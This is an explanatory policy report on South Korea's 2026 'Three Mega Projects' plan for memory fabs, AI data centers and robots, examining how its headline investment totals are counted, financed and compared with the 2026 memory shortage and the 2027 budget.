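# South Korea's $880 billion AI plan compared with national programs in the United States, China, Japan, Taiwan and the Gulf

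## What an investment total counts

On 29 June 2026 the South Korean government announced the Three Mega Projects, a plan for semiconductors, AI data centers and physical AI (AI that senses and acts in the physical world, chiefly through robots, vehicles and factory machines). The press put the total at about 1,350 trillion won, or $880 billion at that month's approximate rate of 1,540 won to the dollar. The headline figures for this plan and for the programs in the United States, China, Japan, Taiwan and the Gulf states measure different things, so they can't be ranked directly. Some consist mostly of what companies intend to spend over many years, others of government grants and loans, and a single total can mix the two.

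### How AI hardware is made and used

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, and running it means doing arithmetic on them very quickly. Logic chips, such as the AI processors sold by the American company Nvidia, do the arithmetic, and memory chips store the numbers. DRAM is fast working memory that loses its contents when the power goes off, while NAND flash is slower and cheaper but keeps them. Memory is the main product of the South Korean companies Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix.

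A processor can work only as fast as its memory delivers data, and ordinary DRAM is too slow for the largest models. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) delivers data faster. Manufacturers stack DRAM chips, run thousands of connections through the stack, and place it beside the processor.

Fabs are factories that make chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers. Memory companies mostly run their own fabs. Nvidia designs its processors but has no fabs, so it pays a foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs, to produce them. The largest foundry is Taiwan's TSMC. Once the wafers are finished, advanced packaging joins the processor and its HBM stacks into one closely connected unit. An AI processor therefore needs foundry wafers, HBM and packaging capacity, and a shortage of any one delays production.

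Thousands of these units go into a data center, and companies usually give its size in gigawatts (GW) of electric power rather than in chips or floor area. S&P Global's *Hyperscaler earnings quarterly* (2026) attributes this to power having become the scarcest resource. One gigawatt would supply about 750,000 American homes, and Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business each reported adding at least one gigawatt of capacity in the last quarter of 2025. In September 2025, S&P Global put the capital cost at $25 billion to $30 billion per gigawatt, leaving out the custom processors that some cloud companies design for themselves. Memory prices have since risen steeply, so the estimate is probably too low for a data center that a company equips today. Unlike a figure in dollars, a figure in gigawatts does not grow when chips become more expensive. It can still mislead, because announcements often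 give the power a site may draw when complete, years before most of it is running.

### The memory shortage of 2025 and 2026

Spending surged because the companies that run AI models wanted more processors and memory than chipmakers could produce. On 1 December 2026, the industry body World Semiconductor Trade Statistics (WSTS) forecast worldwide chip sales of $1.8 trillion for the year. It expected memory sales to rise 345% from 2025 to more than $1 trillion, according to *AI Memory Demand Lifts 2026 Global Semiconductor Sales Outlook to $1.8 Trillion* (EconoTimes, 2026), and logic chip sales to rise 55% to $464.5 billion, according to *WSTS预测：2026年全球半导体市场规模达1.8万亿美元* (IT之家, 2026).

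The forecast looks attainable. Chen (2026) reported in *Global chip sales top US$500 billion in a single quarter* that chip sales came to $702 billion in the first half of the year and $517.7 billion in the third quarter, up 24.1% from the second. Fourth-quarter sales would need to reach about $583 billion, 13% more than in the third, to meet the forecast. The research firm Gartner (2026) had a lower forecast for the year in August, at under $1.6 trillion, but also expected memory's share of chip revenue to rise, from 27% in 2025 to 54% in 2026.

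Very little of this growth came from selling more chips. DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was nearly $200 billion, 369% above a year earlier, while shipments rose only about 4%, according to figures from the research firm Counterpoint reported in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year*. So the average price rose to about four and a half times its level a year before.

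Higher prices inflate the totals that buyers announce. In *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026), TrendForce forecast that the major cloud companies' capital spending (their annual spending on buildings and equipment) would rise 98% in 2026 and another 50% in 2027. It put memory at 47% of that spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. If total spending in 2025 was 100, it rises to 198 in 2026, with 93 going to memory and 105 to everything else, and to 297 in 2027, with 202 going to memory and 95 to everything else. On these numbers, memory accounts for the whole 2027 increase, and combined spending on processors, buildings and power equipment falls by about a tenth. TrendForce made this forecast in August and has since lowered its estimate of 2027 memory revenue, so the real shift may be smaller.

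Buyers of phones and computers also pay for the shortage, since DRAM for phones, PCs and servers is made on the same production lines. Memory makers have moved capacity toward servers, where demand is strong and profits are high, and this has kept phone makers' allotments tight, according to TrendForce research that the Taiwanese reporter 蘇 (2026) summarized in *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲*. The market researcher IDC estimates that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders now take about half of available memory capacity. Gangwar (2026) reports in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* that IDC expects phones to cost 28.7% more on average in 2026 than a year earlier. It forecasts a further increase of 16.5% in 2027, which would bring the average price to $682. IDC expects phone shipments to fall to 953 million in 2027, the first year below a billion since 2012, and PC shipments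 to fall 13.9% in 2026. It expects the sharpest decline in phones under $200, from 533 million sold in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027.

Forecasters disagree about how long the memory shortage will last. IDC expects relief only in the second half of 2028, and Samsung expects the shortage to run through that year because new plants and machines take time to install. TrendForce expects flash prices to fall from early 2027, after Chinese cloud companies cut their orders, but DRAM to remain in short supply, according to 권's *내년 메모리 시장 엇갈린 전망…낸드값 하락·D램 공급 부족* (2026). It also expects DRAM prices to rise more slowly, by 10% to 15% in the last quarter of 2026 and by no more than 5% a quarter in the second half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). This timing is a risk for every memory plan announced in 2026, because a fab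 takes years to build and will sell its chips at the prices in effect when it opens.

### Whose money it is, and what it costs the state

Companies finance most chip investment themselves, from profits, borrowing or new shares. Much of what they announce is a pledge, a stated intention to invest that no contract or law yet enforces. Public money comes in several forms, and their cost to the state differs greatly. The table uses invented interest rates to show what the state pays when a headline total includes $10 billion of each form.

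| Form of money | What the state does | Cost to the state of $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Company capital spending or pledge | Nothing directly | None |
| Grant | Gives money that the company keeps | $10 billion |
| Tax credit | Cuts the tax bill of a company that invests | $10 billion in lost revenue, if companies claim all of it |
| Loan | Lends at 3% when the market rate is 6% | $300 million a year, plus losses if the company fails to repay |
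| Guarantee | Promises to repay the company's lender if the company cannot | Nothing if the company repays; up to $10 billion if it does not |
| State shareholding | Buys shares in the company | $10 billion at the outset, in return for shares that may gain or lose value |

The table sorts government support the way the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, did in slides from 2022. The slides separate budget support, such as grants and tax breaks, from finance on better terms than the market offers. The second group covers cheap loans, sometimes with a government guarantee, and state shareholdings that earn less than a private investor would demand. Cheap finance can change what a company does even when the state gets all its money back. The OECD's *Measuring distortions in international markets* explains that it lowers the company's cost of capital, which lets the company invest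 more or survive heavier losses.

The OECD found in 2026 that companies based in South Korea, Japan and the United States get government support mainly through tax concessions, while Chinese companies get it mainly through grants and cheap loans. Many tax concessions help only profitable companies, so they do little for a new or struggling chipmaker, whereas cheap loans can keep one going.

The OECD's database covers the subsidies that manufacturers actually received. It draws largely on company accounts because many governments disclose too little. Between 2005 and 2024, subsidies to chip companies averaged just over 2% of their sales worldwide; for Chinese chip companies, the figure was close to 10% in 2021 and 2022. Chipmakers invest only part of their revenue, so these subsidies would be a larger share of their investment. The database does not yet include state shareholdings, which is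 a serious gap in an industry where some governments have bought shares to support a national champion.

The loan figures are also open to dispute. Nobody can observe the interest rate a state-backed company would have paid in an open market, so the size of the subsidy depends on the rate chosen for comparison. In the table's example, a market rate of 4% instead of 6% would cut the yearly cost from $300 million to $100 million. VoxChina's *China Subsidy Estimates Depend on an Interest-Rate Yardstick* presents calculations in which this choice alone multiplies the measured benefit of cheap Chinese loans several times. The support may still be large, but any precise ratio between Chinese and foreign subsidies is doubtful.

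### Five questions to ask of any total

1. Who pays? A government that announces $100 billion of company investment may be spending almost nothing itself. The size of the total then says more about the companies' profits and expectations than about public policy, and the companies can change their minds if prices fall.

2. Over how many years? Company capital spending is a yearly figure, while national plans often run for a decade or longer. World sales of chipmaking machines offer a sense of scale. The industry association SEMI (2026) forecast $165.9 billion for 2026, so a single country's plan for several hundred billion dollars of fabs has to stretch over many years.

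3. In which country? A multinational's capital spending covers its plants everywhere, and the government at home and the government abroad may each claim the same factory. Location also differs from benefit. A country that hosts a data center but makes no advanced chips sends much of the cost abroad to pay for processors and memory.

4. How firm is the commitment? A budget law, a signed contract and a speech carry different weight, and one figure can blend them. SK Hynix told investors in October 2026 that its DRAM and HBM output was in effect sold out through the end of 2029. That statement, as 권 reported it, added contracts still under negotiation to those already signed. For long-term contracts alone, the company gave a figure of at least 50% of its capacity for 2027 and 2028.

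5. Was it counted before? Governments often fold earlier projects into a new plan. Double counting also happens when someone adds a subsidy to the investment it supports: if a company builds a $10 billion fab and the state refunds $2.5 billion through a tax credit, the fab still costs $10 billion, not $12.5 billion. And a cloud company's payment for memory can appear once in a data center total and again in a fab total, when the memory maker spends the same money on a new plant.

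Suppose two countries each announce a $100 billion chip plan. In the first, companies have signed contracts to spend the whole sum at home within two years, and none of it appeared in an earlier plan, so new spending averages $50 billion a year. The second country's plan runs for ten years, and half of the money comes from projects announced earlier. That leaves $50 billion of new spending, or $5 billion a year, a tenth of the first country's yearly amount.

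## South Korea: what the June 2026 plan contains

The $880 billion total for the Three Mega Projects, or 1,350 trillion won, combines two planned investments. Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix intend to spend 800 trillion won on four memory fabs in the southwest, and three business groups intend to spend 550 trillion won on AI data centers. The plan also includes packaging plants, chip research, robot targets and earlier completion dates for fabs near Seoul. The government and the press published totals from $518 billion to more than $3 trillion, depending on which parts of the plan they counted.

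President Lee Jae Myung presented the plan at a televised briefing with Samsung's chairman, Lee Jae-yong, and Chey Tae-won, chairman of SK Group, the conglomerate that includes SK Hynix. The accounting firm Samil PwC's *Q&A로보는 ‘3대메가프로젝트’* (2026) has the fullest list of items, which the table combines with statements by ministries and companies. The government set no end date for the plan as a whole, which Samil PwC describes as lasting ten years or more.

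| Item | Place | Who | Sum | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four memory fabs | Gwangju and South Jeolla | Samsung (two), SK Hynix (two) | 800 trillion won ($519 billion) | None from the companies; the industry minister wants the first completion in 2029 |
| HBM packaging plants | Chungcheong | Samsung, SK Hynix | 81 trillion won ($53 billion) | No date |
| AI data centers, first phase: 8.4 GW | Ulsan, Donghae, Sejong and other places outside Seoul | SK, GS, Naver | 550 trillion won ($357 billion) | Construction to start by mid-2028, operation from 2029 |
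| AI data centers, second phase: 10 GW more | Not settled | SK | Brings the data center total to over 1,000 trillion won ($649 billion) | 2035 |
| Research on new kinds of chips | Nationwide | Government | Over 30 trillion won ($19 billion) | Over 15 years |
| Earlier completion of fabs | Yongin and Pyeongtaek, near Seoul | Samsung, SK Hynix | Outside the $880 billion | 2033 to 2040 for Yongin |
| Robots and other physical AI | Saemangeum, Daegu and North Gyeongsang | Hyundai Motor and others | No overall sum | Targets for 2028 and 2030 |

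### What the government wants from it

Samsung and SK Hynix make about two-thirds of the world's memory chips (Kim, 2026, *South Korean tech giants will invest $518 billion in chip plants*, Associated Press). The plan is mainly meant to keep that lead. According to Caixin Global, the president's chief of staff, Kang Hoon-sik, argued that South Korea must add capacity ahead of demand or lose customers to rivals such as the American memory maker Micron. He denied that the government had pressed the companies to invest.

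The government based its case on a forecast that the memory market would grow from about $200 billion in 2026 to $800 billion in 2030, which 박 (2026) reported for Financial News in *"3S 전략으로 초격차 유지"… '대체불가 K반도체' 키운다*. That forecast was out of date within six months, since WSTS now expects sales to exceed $800 billion in 2026. But the jump reflects higher prices, which new fabs would help bring down, so it is weak evidence of how many more chips buyers will want in the 2030s.

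The plan's second purpose is to speed up economic growth. South Korea's working-age population is shrinking, and its main exports have changed little in twenty years. Samil PwC counts six products that entered the country's top ten exports between 1985 and 2005, but only one between 2005 and 2024. The government hopes to add robots and data center equipment to the top ten.

Lee also wants more industry outside the capital region, which produces 53% of national output, according to *수도권 GRDP 53% 집중…3대 메가, 지역균형발전 신호탄?* (임, 2026). The southwest has few large industrial centers and has long been poorer than the rest of the country. It is also a political base of Lee's Democratic Party. Still, the companies have business reasons to look beyond Seoul. The industry minister, Kim Jung-kwan, said that a single production base near the capital was no longer enough because of limits on power and water.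 Samsung expects government help with electricity, water, workers and living conditions in Gwangju.

The plan's regional aim conflicts with its aim of building quickly. A company can add capacity fastest where it already has trained workers, suppliers and power lines, which for Samsung and SK Hynix mostly means near Seoul. The plan therefore speeds up construction there while opening a new base in the southwest.

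### The four southwestern fabs

Samsung and SK Hynix would each spend 400 trillion won on two fabs, or about $130 billion per fab. Besides buildings and machines, the sum covers suppliers and a local workforce, according to the ministries' description reported by 안 (2026) in *"서남권 800조원 등 전례 없는 투자"⋯반도체·피지컬AI·AI데이터센터 대도약*. Together, the two companies would spend 800 trillion won, which is more than the government's yearly budget of about 728 trillion won and more than three times what SEMI expects chipmakers worldwide to spend on new machines in 2026.

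Neither company has settled on a site. Samsung named Gwangju as its candidate, and local proposals there include the grounds of a military air base that is due to move. SK Hynix said only that it would build in the southwest. The choice of Gwangju and South Jeolla angered neighboring North Jeolla, which had asked for part of the chip investment. Its incoming governor's transition team held a protest rally the next day and demanded chip factories and more money for physical AI (김, 2026, *정부, 광주·전남은 800조-전북은 0조…노골적 차별*).

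The dates are even less certain. The two companies gave no completion date, and SK Hynix said it would spend in stages, depending on market demand and board approval, so it could slow down or stop if memory prices fall. But Kang said the government aimed to finish the fabs before Lee's term ends in 2030, and pointed to Japan's experience with a chip plant in Kumamoto. In August the industry minister set 2029 as the target for the first completion, according to Money Today's *Minister of Trade, Industry and Energy* (2026).

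That would be very fast by SK's own standard. Chey said at the briefing that SK Hynix needed nine years to establish its main cluster near Seoul. At that pace, a project started in 2026 would take until 2035. Even a 2029 opening would come after the second half of 2028, when IDC expects the memory shortage to ease.

The government promised to cut the time it takes to approve and develop industrial complexes, which has been more than ten years, by more than half. It also promised to supply the southwestern cluster with power, mainly renewable and nuclear, and to plan new towns with housing and schools for workers. Bae (2026) described these measures in *South Korea to pour 1,500 trillion won into non-capital regions*. Officials dismissed doubts about whether the region has enough power and water.

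### Packaging, suppliers and research

Under the plan, the capital region and the southwest would make memory chips, and Chungcheong, in the center of the country, would package them. Samsung intends to spend 56 trillion won on HBM plants in the Chungcheong towns of Cheonan and Onyang, according to Reuters. If the government's 81 trillion won covers the same plants, SK Hynix's share would be 25 trillion won. Separately from the 81 trillion won, SK Hynix plans to spend 100 trillion won in Cheongju, another Chungcheong city, where it wants to make more NAND flash.

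The southeast would supply materials, parts and equipment. Busan is to get a publicly run fab for power chips, which control electric current in cars and other machines, and Gumi would test chips for weapons. Lee (2026), of Pusan National University's semiconductor institute, reports in *대한민국 3대 메가프로젝트 브리핑* that the government wants domestic companies to provide half of the materials, parts and equipment that South Korean chipmakers use. The government announced no investment total for the southeast.

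The research program is small by comparison, at about 2 trillion won a year. It covers new kinds of memory, AI chips for servers and for devices such as robots, and defense chips. South Korean companies are weaker in most of these fields than in memory, so the program is the semiconductor project's main attempt to reduce the country's dependence on memory chips.

### Earlier dates near Seoul

SK Hynix now plans to finish its fourth fab at Yongin, south of Seoul, in 2033 instead of 2045. Samsung is to finish its separate complex there seven years early, in 2040 according to Caixin Global. Samsung will also now build its fifth and sixth production lines at Pyeongtaek at the same time instead of one after the other, which should save three to four years.

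With these changes, the government aims to double the country's DRAM production capacity within five years. They will probably affect memory supply in that period more than the new southwestern cluster will, because construction at Pyeongtaek and Yongin is already under way. They add nothing to the $880 billion, because building planned fabs sooner raises annual spending but not the number of fabs.

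The Next Web's *South Korea bets $880bn to win the AI era* (2026) wrongly applies the speed-up of up to 12 years to the new southwestern fabs, which it says were moved up from the late 2040s to the mid-2030s. Reuters and 박 tie the speed-up to SK Hynix's site at Yongin, and Chey's dates of 2045 and 2033 confirm this.

### Data centers

In the first phase, SK would build 5 GW of data center capacity, the energy and retail group GS 2.4 GW, and the internet company Naver 1 GW. Samil PwC puts the capacity of all South Korean data centers in 2026 at 2.57 GW, so the first phase alone would more than triple it. In the second phase, SK would expand to 15 GW by 2035, bringing the three groups' total to 18.4 GW. *Pouring 1,000 trillion into the 'heart of AI'* (Han, 2026) reports that the government wants the country to be the Asia-Pacific region's largest AI hub by 2035.

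The 550 trillion won comes to 65 trillion won (about $43 billion) per gigawatt, well above S&P Global's 2025 estimate of $25 billion to $30 billion. Higher memory prices could account for part of the difference. SK's long-term figure of 1,000 trillion won for 15 GW gives nearly the same cost per gigawatt. At that rate, all 18.4 GW would cost about 1,200 trillion won, which is consistent with the science minister's forecast of more than 1,000 trillion.

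The schedule is tight. The government wants construction to begin by the first half of 2028, but The Next Web and Bae report that the full 8.4 GW is due in 2029. Samil PwC's summary of the plan is more plausible, with the data centers starting to operate in stages from 2029.

Some of the locations are also unclear. Samil PwC's overview places all of SK's 5 GW in the southeastern port of Ulsan, but its map spreads 7 GW of SK projects over five regions, with only 1 GW in Ulsan. GS has chosen Donghae, on the east coast, and Naver has chosen the Sejong area.

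The three groups may not pay the whole sum themselves, because the ministries' figure includes investment they hope to attract from others. SK Telecom, the SK company in charge of the data centers, said in a regulatory filing that it was considering funding from large foreign technology companies and other overseas investors.

The government wants the data center operators to favor AI processors and software from South Korean companies. If they buy mainly from Nvidia instead, much of the 550 trillion won will go abroad, although some would return as payment for South Korean HBM.

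### Robots

The plan sets several targets for physical AI but gives it relatively little money. The government wants South Korea to be one of the top three makers of AI robots and the world leader in physical AI by 2030. It also wants to raise the country's share of the world market for humanoid robots from 1% in 2025 to 20%. The Next Web and Lee both report the 20% target without a date.

The measures behind the targets are more modest:

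- Companies are to develop humanoids for ten industries and start selling them in 2028. An alliance of about 1,500 organizations would put more than 1,000 specialized robots a year into factories and other workplaces.
- "Data factories" in ten industries would record how people and machines do their work. Developers need such data to train robots, and the government wants a South Korean foundation model, a general AI model that companies can adapt to many kinds of robot, within three years.
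- Research money would go to actuators (the motors that move a robot's joints), hands and sensors, which South Korean robot makers now largely import. The government also plans to train 10,000 specialists in five years.
- Hyundai Motor would build a robot "foundry" and a cluster of parts makers at Saemangeum, an area of reclaimed land in North Jeolla. Car and appliance suppliers around Daegu would get help to switch to robot parts.

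The government also intends to buy humanoids for schools, the armed forces and disaster response. These steps could create an initial market, but reaching a fifth of world sales would require South Korean companies to win customers abroad from Chinese competitors. The industry minister warned at the briefing that Chinese makers were already mass-producing humanoids.

### Why the published totals differ

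The large differences between the published totals come from what each one includes. Exchange rates explain almost none of the spread. For the same 800 trillion won, the Associated Press reported $518 billion, *Samsung, SK hynix pledge $519 bil. for southwestern chip hub* (Yi, 2026) reported $519 billion, and Caixin Global reported $520 billion.

| Published total | In won | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
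| $518 billion | 800 trillion | The four southwestern fabs |
| More than $576 billion | Not stated | Apparently the fabs and the packaging plants |
| $880 billion | 1,350 trillion | The fabs and the first phase of data centers |
| 1,461 trillion won (about $949 billion) | 1,461 trillion | The fabs, data centers, packaging and research |
| $971 billion | 1,500 trillion | A round figure for investment outside the capital region |
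| 1,558 trillion won (about $1.01 trillion) | 1,558 trillion | The government's total for three provincial regions |
| 2,500 trillion won (about $1.6 trillion) | 2,500 trillion | Apparently SK's long-term plans and Samsung's Gwangju fabs |
| $3.25 trillion | Nearly 5,000 trillion | Samsung's and SK's long-term plans |

The South China Morning Post's *South Korea unveils US$576 billion megaprojects to dominate AI, chip market* (2026), a Reuters story, gives the $576 billion figure without a breakdown. The figure probably refers to fabs and packaging, which together come to 881 trillion won, or $571 billion at the rate Reuters used that day, though this leaves $5 billion unexplained.

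The $880 billion is Bloomberg's total, which The Next Web repeated. It leaves out the packaging plants and the research. It may also count some money twice, if Samsung and SK Hynix fund the fabs with earnings from memory sales to the data centers.

*AI·반도체에 2500조… ‘대한민국 대도약’ 시동* (박, 2026), in the newspaper Segye Ilbo, gives a total of 2,500 trillion won, including about 1,000 trillion for data centers and 1,100 trillion for chips. Those two amounts are SK's long-term figures, and Samsung's 400 trillion won in Gwangju would account for the rest.

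The official figure of 1,558 trillion won is harder to explain. *Mega-project plan envisions Korea as 'super-gap' industrial power* (Theresia, 2026), an article on the presidential office's website, gives it as the cost of turning three provincial regions into centers of advanced industry. The article has no itemized list that adds up to this figure, and the government items that Samil PwC lists fall 97 trillion won short of it.

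The best clue is a set of regional totals that Lee compiled from company announcements in early July.

| Region (trillion won) | Samsung | SK | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southwest | 425 | 470 | 1 | 896 |
| Chungcheong | 140 | 100 | 152, mostly data centers | 392 |
| Yeongnam (the southeast) | 60 | 140 | 112, including Hanwha 55 and Hyundai Motor 42 | 312 |
| Sum | 625 | 710 | 265 | 1,600 |

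Without Hyundai Motor's 42 trillion won, the sum is exactly 1,558 trillion, but the match with the 29 June total is probably a coincidence. Hyundai Motor and the defense and shipbuilding group Hanwha both signed investment agreements at a briefing for the southeast on 3 July, according to Busan Metropolitan City (2026), and there is no obvious reason why the earlier total would include Hanwha but not Hyundai Motor.

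The regional figures include batteries, medicines, ships and aircraft as well as chips and data centers, which may explain why the official total is larger than the list of projects. If the government calculated its 1,558 trillion won total in a similar way, part of it has little to do with AI.

### Samsung's and SK's company-wide plans

The totals of around $3 trillion add up everything Samsung and SK said they would invest in South Korea. Samil PwC puts Samsung's plans at 2,655 trillion won and SK's at 2,100 trillion, or 4,755 trillion together ($3.1 trillion). *South Korea unveils massive tech projects* (Yang, 2026) rounded this up to nearly 5,000 trillion won and presented it as the size of the government's plan.

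Samsung gave a lower figure of 2,450 trillion won between 2026 and 2040 in its regulatory filing, of which 2,100 trillion would go to chip clusters. The larger figure probably includes sister companies, since Samil PwC lists projects by Samsung's battery, shipbuilding and electronic parts businesses. Spread evenly over the 15 years, the total in the filing is about 163 trillion won ($106 billion) a year.

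SK's 2,100 trillion won consists of 1,000 trillion for data centers and 1,100 trillion for chips. The chip money would go to Yongin (600 trillion), the southwest (400 trillion) and Cheongju (100 trillion). Chey said SK expected to invest more than 100 trillion won a year on average over the next ten years. At that rate, the group would spend a little over 1,000 trillion won by 2036, about half of the total. The rest would have to come later or from partners, unless SK spends far more each year than Chey's minimum.

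Samsung and SK plan to spend 2,630 trillion won near Seoul, or 55% of their combined plans. Samsung would spend 2,030 trillion of this at Pyeongtaek and Yongin, and SK would spend 600 trillion at Yongin. The $3 trillion total is therefore a poor measure of the effort to move industry to the provinces. Both groups also included investments they had planned before June.

### What was new in June

The southwestern fabs are the clearest case of new investment. SK Hynix called its part a new operation alongside its existing plants, and Samsung said it had to prepare a new production base sooner because investment at its existing ones had accelerated. The news leaked a day early. 이데일리 forecast more than 1,500 trillion won of provincial investment by the two groups in *삼성·SK, 호남·충청·영남에 '1500조+α' 쏟아붓는다* (2026), and Bloomberg's Kang and Kim reported a larger sum in *Samsung, SK reportedly to invest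 $1.3 trillion over 10 years* (2026).

Yongin and Pyeongtaek are among the projects that the plan brought forward. The government announced Samsung's Yongin complex in March 2023 as a 300 trillion won investment in "system semiconductors", the South Korean term for chips other than memory (Ministry of Land, Infrastructure, and Transport, *300 trillion won, creating the world’s largest ‘high-tech system semiconductor cluster’*, 2023). In June 2026 the government counted Yongin's earlier completion among the steps toward doubling capacity for DRAM, a type of memory, so the site's purpose seems to have changed.

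It is harder to tell how much of the investment in packaging plants and data centers is new. Samsung already makes HBM in Chungcheong, and neither Samsung nor the data center companies said how much of the investment they had planned before June. Of the 1,350 trillion won total, 800 trillion, or about 59%, is clearly new. The new share of the remaining 550 trillion is unknown.

The total has kept growing since the announcement. At the July briefing in the southeast, the parts maker Samsung Electro-Mechanics confirmed 15 trillion won for its Busan plant by 2040. A day later, *제조업 심장에 'AI·로봇' 심는다…영남·강원에 342조 초격차 투자* (남, 2026) put the whole program at more than 2,000 trillion won.

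## South Korea: who pays and what has happened since June

Companies are to pay nearly all of the 1,350 trillion won. The government's 2027 budget bill set aside 21.3 trillion won ($13.8 billion) for the Three Mega Projects and AI, and more than half of that was for AI models, processors and public services rather than fabs or data centers. By early December 2026 the government had picked a military airport in Gwangju as the site for the southwestern cluster, and the National Assembly had passed the budget but not the Mega-Zone Act, the main law meant to speed up construction.

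### Where the companies would find the money

Samsung and SK Hynix would pay for the fabs mainly from memory profits, which have soared because of the shortage. Worldwide DRAM revenue rose from about $43 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to nearly $200 billion a year later. Producers made few extra chips, so most of the additional $157 billion must have been profit. The two companies' share, about two-thirds, would be about $105 billion, or 160 trillion won, in one quarter. Even after tax, two or three such quarters would cover a year of both groups' planned investment, which is at least 263 trillion won.

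At 2025 memory prices, the plan looks much harder to afford. Two-thirds of DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was about 44 trillion won, or 175 trillion at an annual rate. That annual figure, before production costs, is only two-thirds of what the groups plan to invest each year. Both groups sell other products, but if memory prices returned to that level, they would have to borrow heavily, bring in partners or build more slowly. They must also pay for factories in the United States, where South Korea has pledged to invest.

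The data centers depend more on outside money. At the plan's average of about 65 trillion won per gigawatt, GS's 2.4 GW would cost about 157 trillion won ($102 billion) and Naver's 1 GW about 65 trillion ($43 billion). Neither group makes memory chips, so the shortage raises their costs but not their income. SK's 5 GW would cost about 327 trillion won, and SK Hynix's fabs will need much of the group's cash at the same time. This helps explain why SK Telecom is considering foreign technology companies and other overseas investors. The three groups could also borrow against long-term contracts with the data centers' customers, but lenders would probably want those contracts signed first.

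### The 2027 budget

Financial News' *Government to invest 12 trillion won in public AI* (2026) lists what the 21.3 trillion won in the September budget bill was for.

| Purpose | Trillion won | Main items |
|---|---|---|
| AI models, processors and public services | 12.0 | 3.9 for 10,000 Nvidia processors, 0.8 for training data, 0.25 for public AI services |
| Chips | 4.2 | 2.6 for a new special account, 1.5 for the southwestern cluster |
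| Physical AI | 3.1 | Trials in eight sectors |
| Power, water and industrial land | 1.8 | 0.7 for the power grid, 0.75 in new capital for two state utilities, 0.2 for Saemangeum |
| Data center equipment | 0.2 | Research, a test laboratory and help for suppliers |
| Total | 21.3 | |

The processors are for a South Korean AI model that the government wants to be among the world's best. At 3.9 trillion won for 10,000 processors, each would cost 390 million won, or about $250,000, which seems high. The sum probably includes servers, memory and networking, unless one of the two figures is wrong.

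Support for the fabs is much smaller, at about 6 trillion won for chips, power, water and land together. If the state spent that much every year for a decade, the 60 trillion won would equal 7.5% of the 800 trillion that Samsung and SK Hynix intend to spend in the southwest, and some of it would go to other regions. The money for the two utilities, Korea Electric Power Corporation (KEPCO) and the water company K-water, would be a capital injection into companies the state controls, not a grant to chipmakers. It would let the utilities invest more in power lines and water supply.

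The southwestern cluster would also get grants for infrastructure, suppliers and training from 2027 to 2030. Financial News' *Semiconductor, AI, and Regional Medical School Projects Exempted from Preliminary Feasibility Reviews* (2026) gives the total as 6 trillion won in one sentence and 600 billion in another. The larger figure is almost certainly right, because it works out to 1.5 trillion won a year over four years, the same amount the 2027 bill gave the cluster.

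### Longer programs and tax credits

Several other programs run for more than a year, and they overlap too much for their amounts to be added together. The longest is the chip research program, worth more than 30 trillion won over 15 years.

The National Growth Fund is older than the June plan and has a wider purpose. In April the Financial Services Commission's *High-tech Industry Investment Worth KRW50 Trillion-plus Planned for Five Years* (2026) described 35 trillion won of investment through about 20 types of fund and 15 trillion invested directly in companies, along with low-interest loans for smaller companies. The fund's list of projects includes vaccines, display screens and defense as well as AI, energy infrastructure and Saemangeum. Part of the 50 trillion won is private money. In the riskiest projects, the public share takes losses first, which makes it more valuable to private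 investors than its size suggests.

Tax credits could cost the state more than any of these programs. A 10% credit on the 800 trillion won for the southwestern fabs, for example, would cost 80 trillion won in lost revenue if all the spending qualified and the companies had enough taxable profit to use it. They probably would have enough, at least at first, because memory profits are so high.

The government is considering more tax relief. In July, *반도체 추가세수로 기금 신설…메가프로젝트 재원으로 쓴다* (성 and 김, 2026) reported that the ruling party was considering corporate and income tax cuts and special subsidies for companies in the new industrial zones. The same month, the industry minister said South Korea would use budgets, funds and state-backed finance to support its companies on the same scale as the United States, Japan and China (Financial News, *Top-Level Regulatory Exceptions for Semiconductor Mega-Zones*,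 2026).

### A fund from the chip boom

The shortage has also increased the state's tax revenue from the chipmakers' profits. On 5 July the government and the ruling Democratic Party announced that they would put the extra revenue into a new Future Fund instead of spending it through a supplementary budget. They intended the fund to support the Three Mega Projects, along with housing, jobs and start-ups for people in their twenties and thirties.

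The government proposed a fund of 162.3 trillion won ($105 billion). The conservative People Power Party, the main opposition, wanted to use the extra revenue to repay government debt instead. This became the main dispute over the 2027 budget, and the two parties settled it on 2 December, hours before the legal deadline. The Korea Times' *National Assembly passes record 825 trillion won budget for 2027* (2026) reports that the Assembly created the fund but lowered the limit on how much the government can change the fund's spending without parliamentary approval from 30% to 20%. The parties also cut the fund's planned spending for 2027 from 45.4 trillion won to 39 trillion, according to *2년 연속 시한 지킨 825조원 예산안…여야 '자평' 속 혁신당 '밀실 심사'* (조, 2026).

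The Assembly passed the whole budget by 181 votes to 34, with 36 abstentions. At 825 trillion won, it is 13.3% larger than the original budget for 2026 (Korea Pro's *South Korea’s 2027 budget aims to spread chip gains* (2026)). The Assembly cut 6.2 trillion won from the government's bill and added 10.3 trillion, so parts of the 21.3 trillion for the projects and AI may have changed. The Future Fund's 39 trillion should not be added to the 21.3 trillion, because much of the fund has other purposes and some of the project money may come from it.

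The opposition's case for repaying debt is that the boom may be short. Lower debt reduces interest costs permanently, whereas a new program may still need money after the extra revenue is gone. The government can reply that the fund is itself a reserve. If the fund receives the full 162.3 trillion won, spending 39 trillion in 2027 would leave about 123 trillion for later years. But the reserve protects later budgets only if the Assembly leaves it alone, and the December deal already used some of it to pay for spending the parties had added to the budget.

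### The airport site

In July the industry minister named the Gwangju military airport as the site for the southwestern cluster. At a review meeting that President Lee chaired on 10 August, the government set a target of moving the air base by 2028, according to 헤럴드경제 미주판's *메가특구법, 연내 제정·전담 조직 신설…주 52시간 예외 결론 유보* (2026).

An airport has large, flat grounds and a single owner, so it should be easier to acquire than farmland with hundreds of owners. But if the air force leaves in 2028, the 2029 target for the first fab will be hard to meet. Builders will have two years at most, unless they can start on part of the site earlier.

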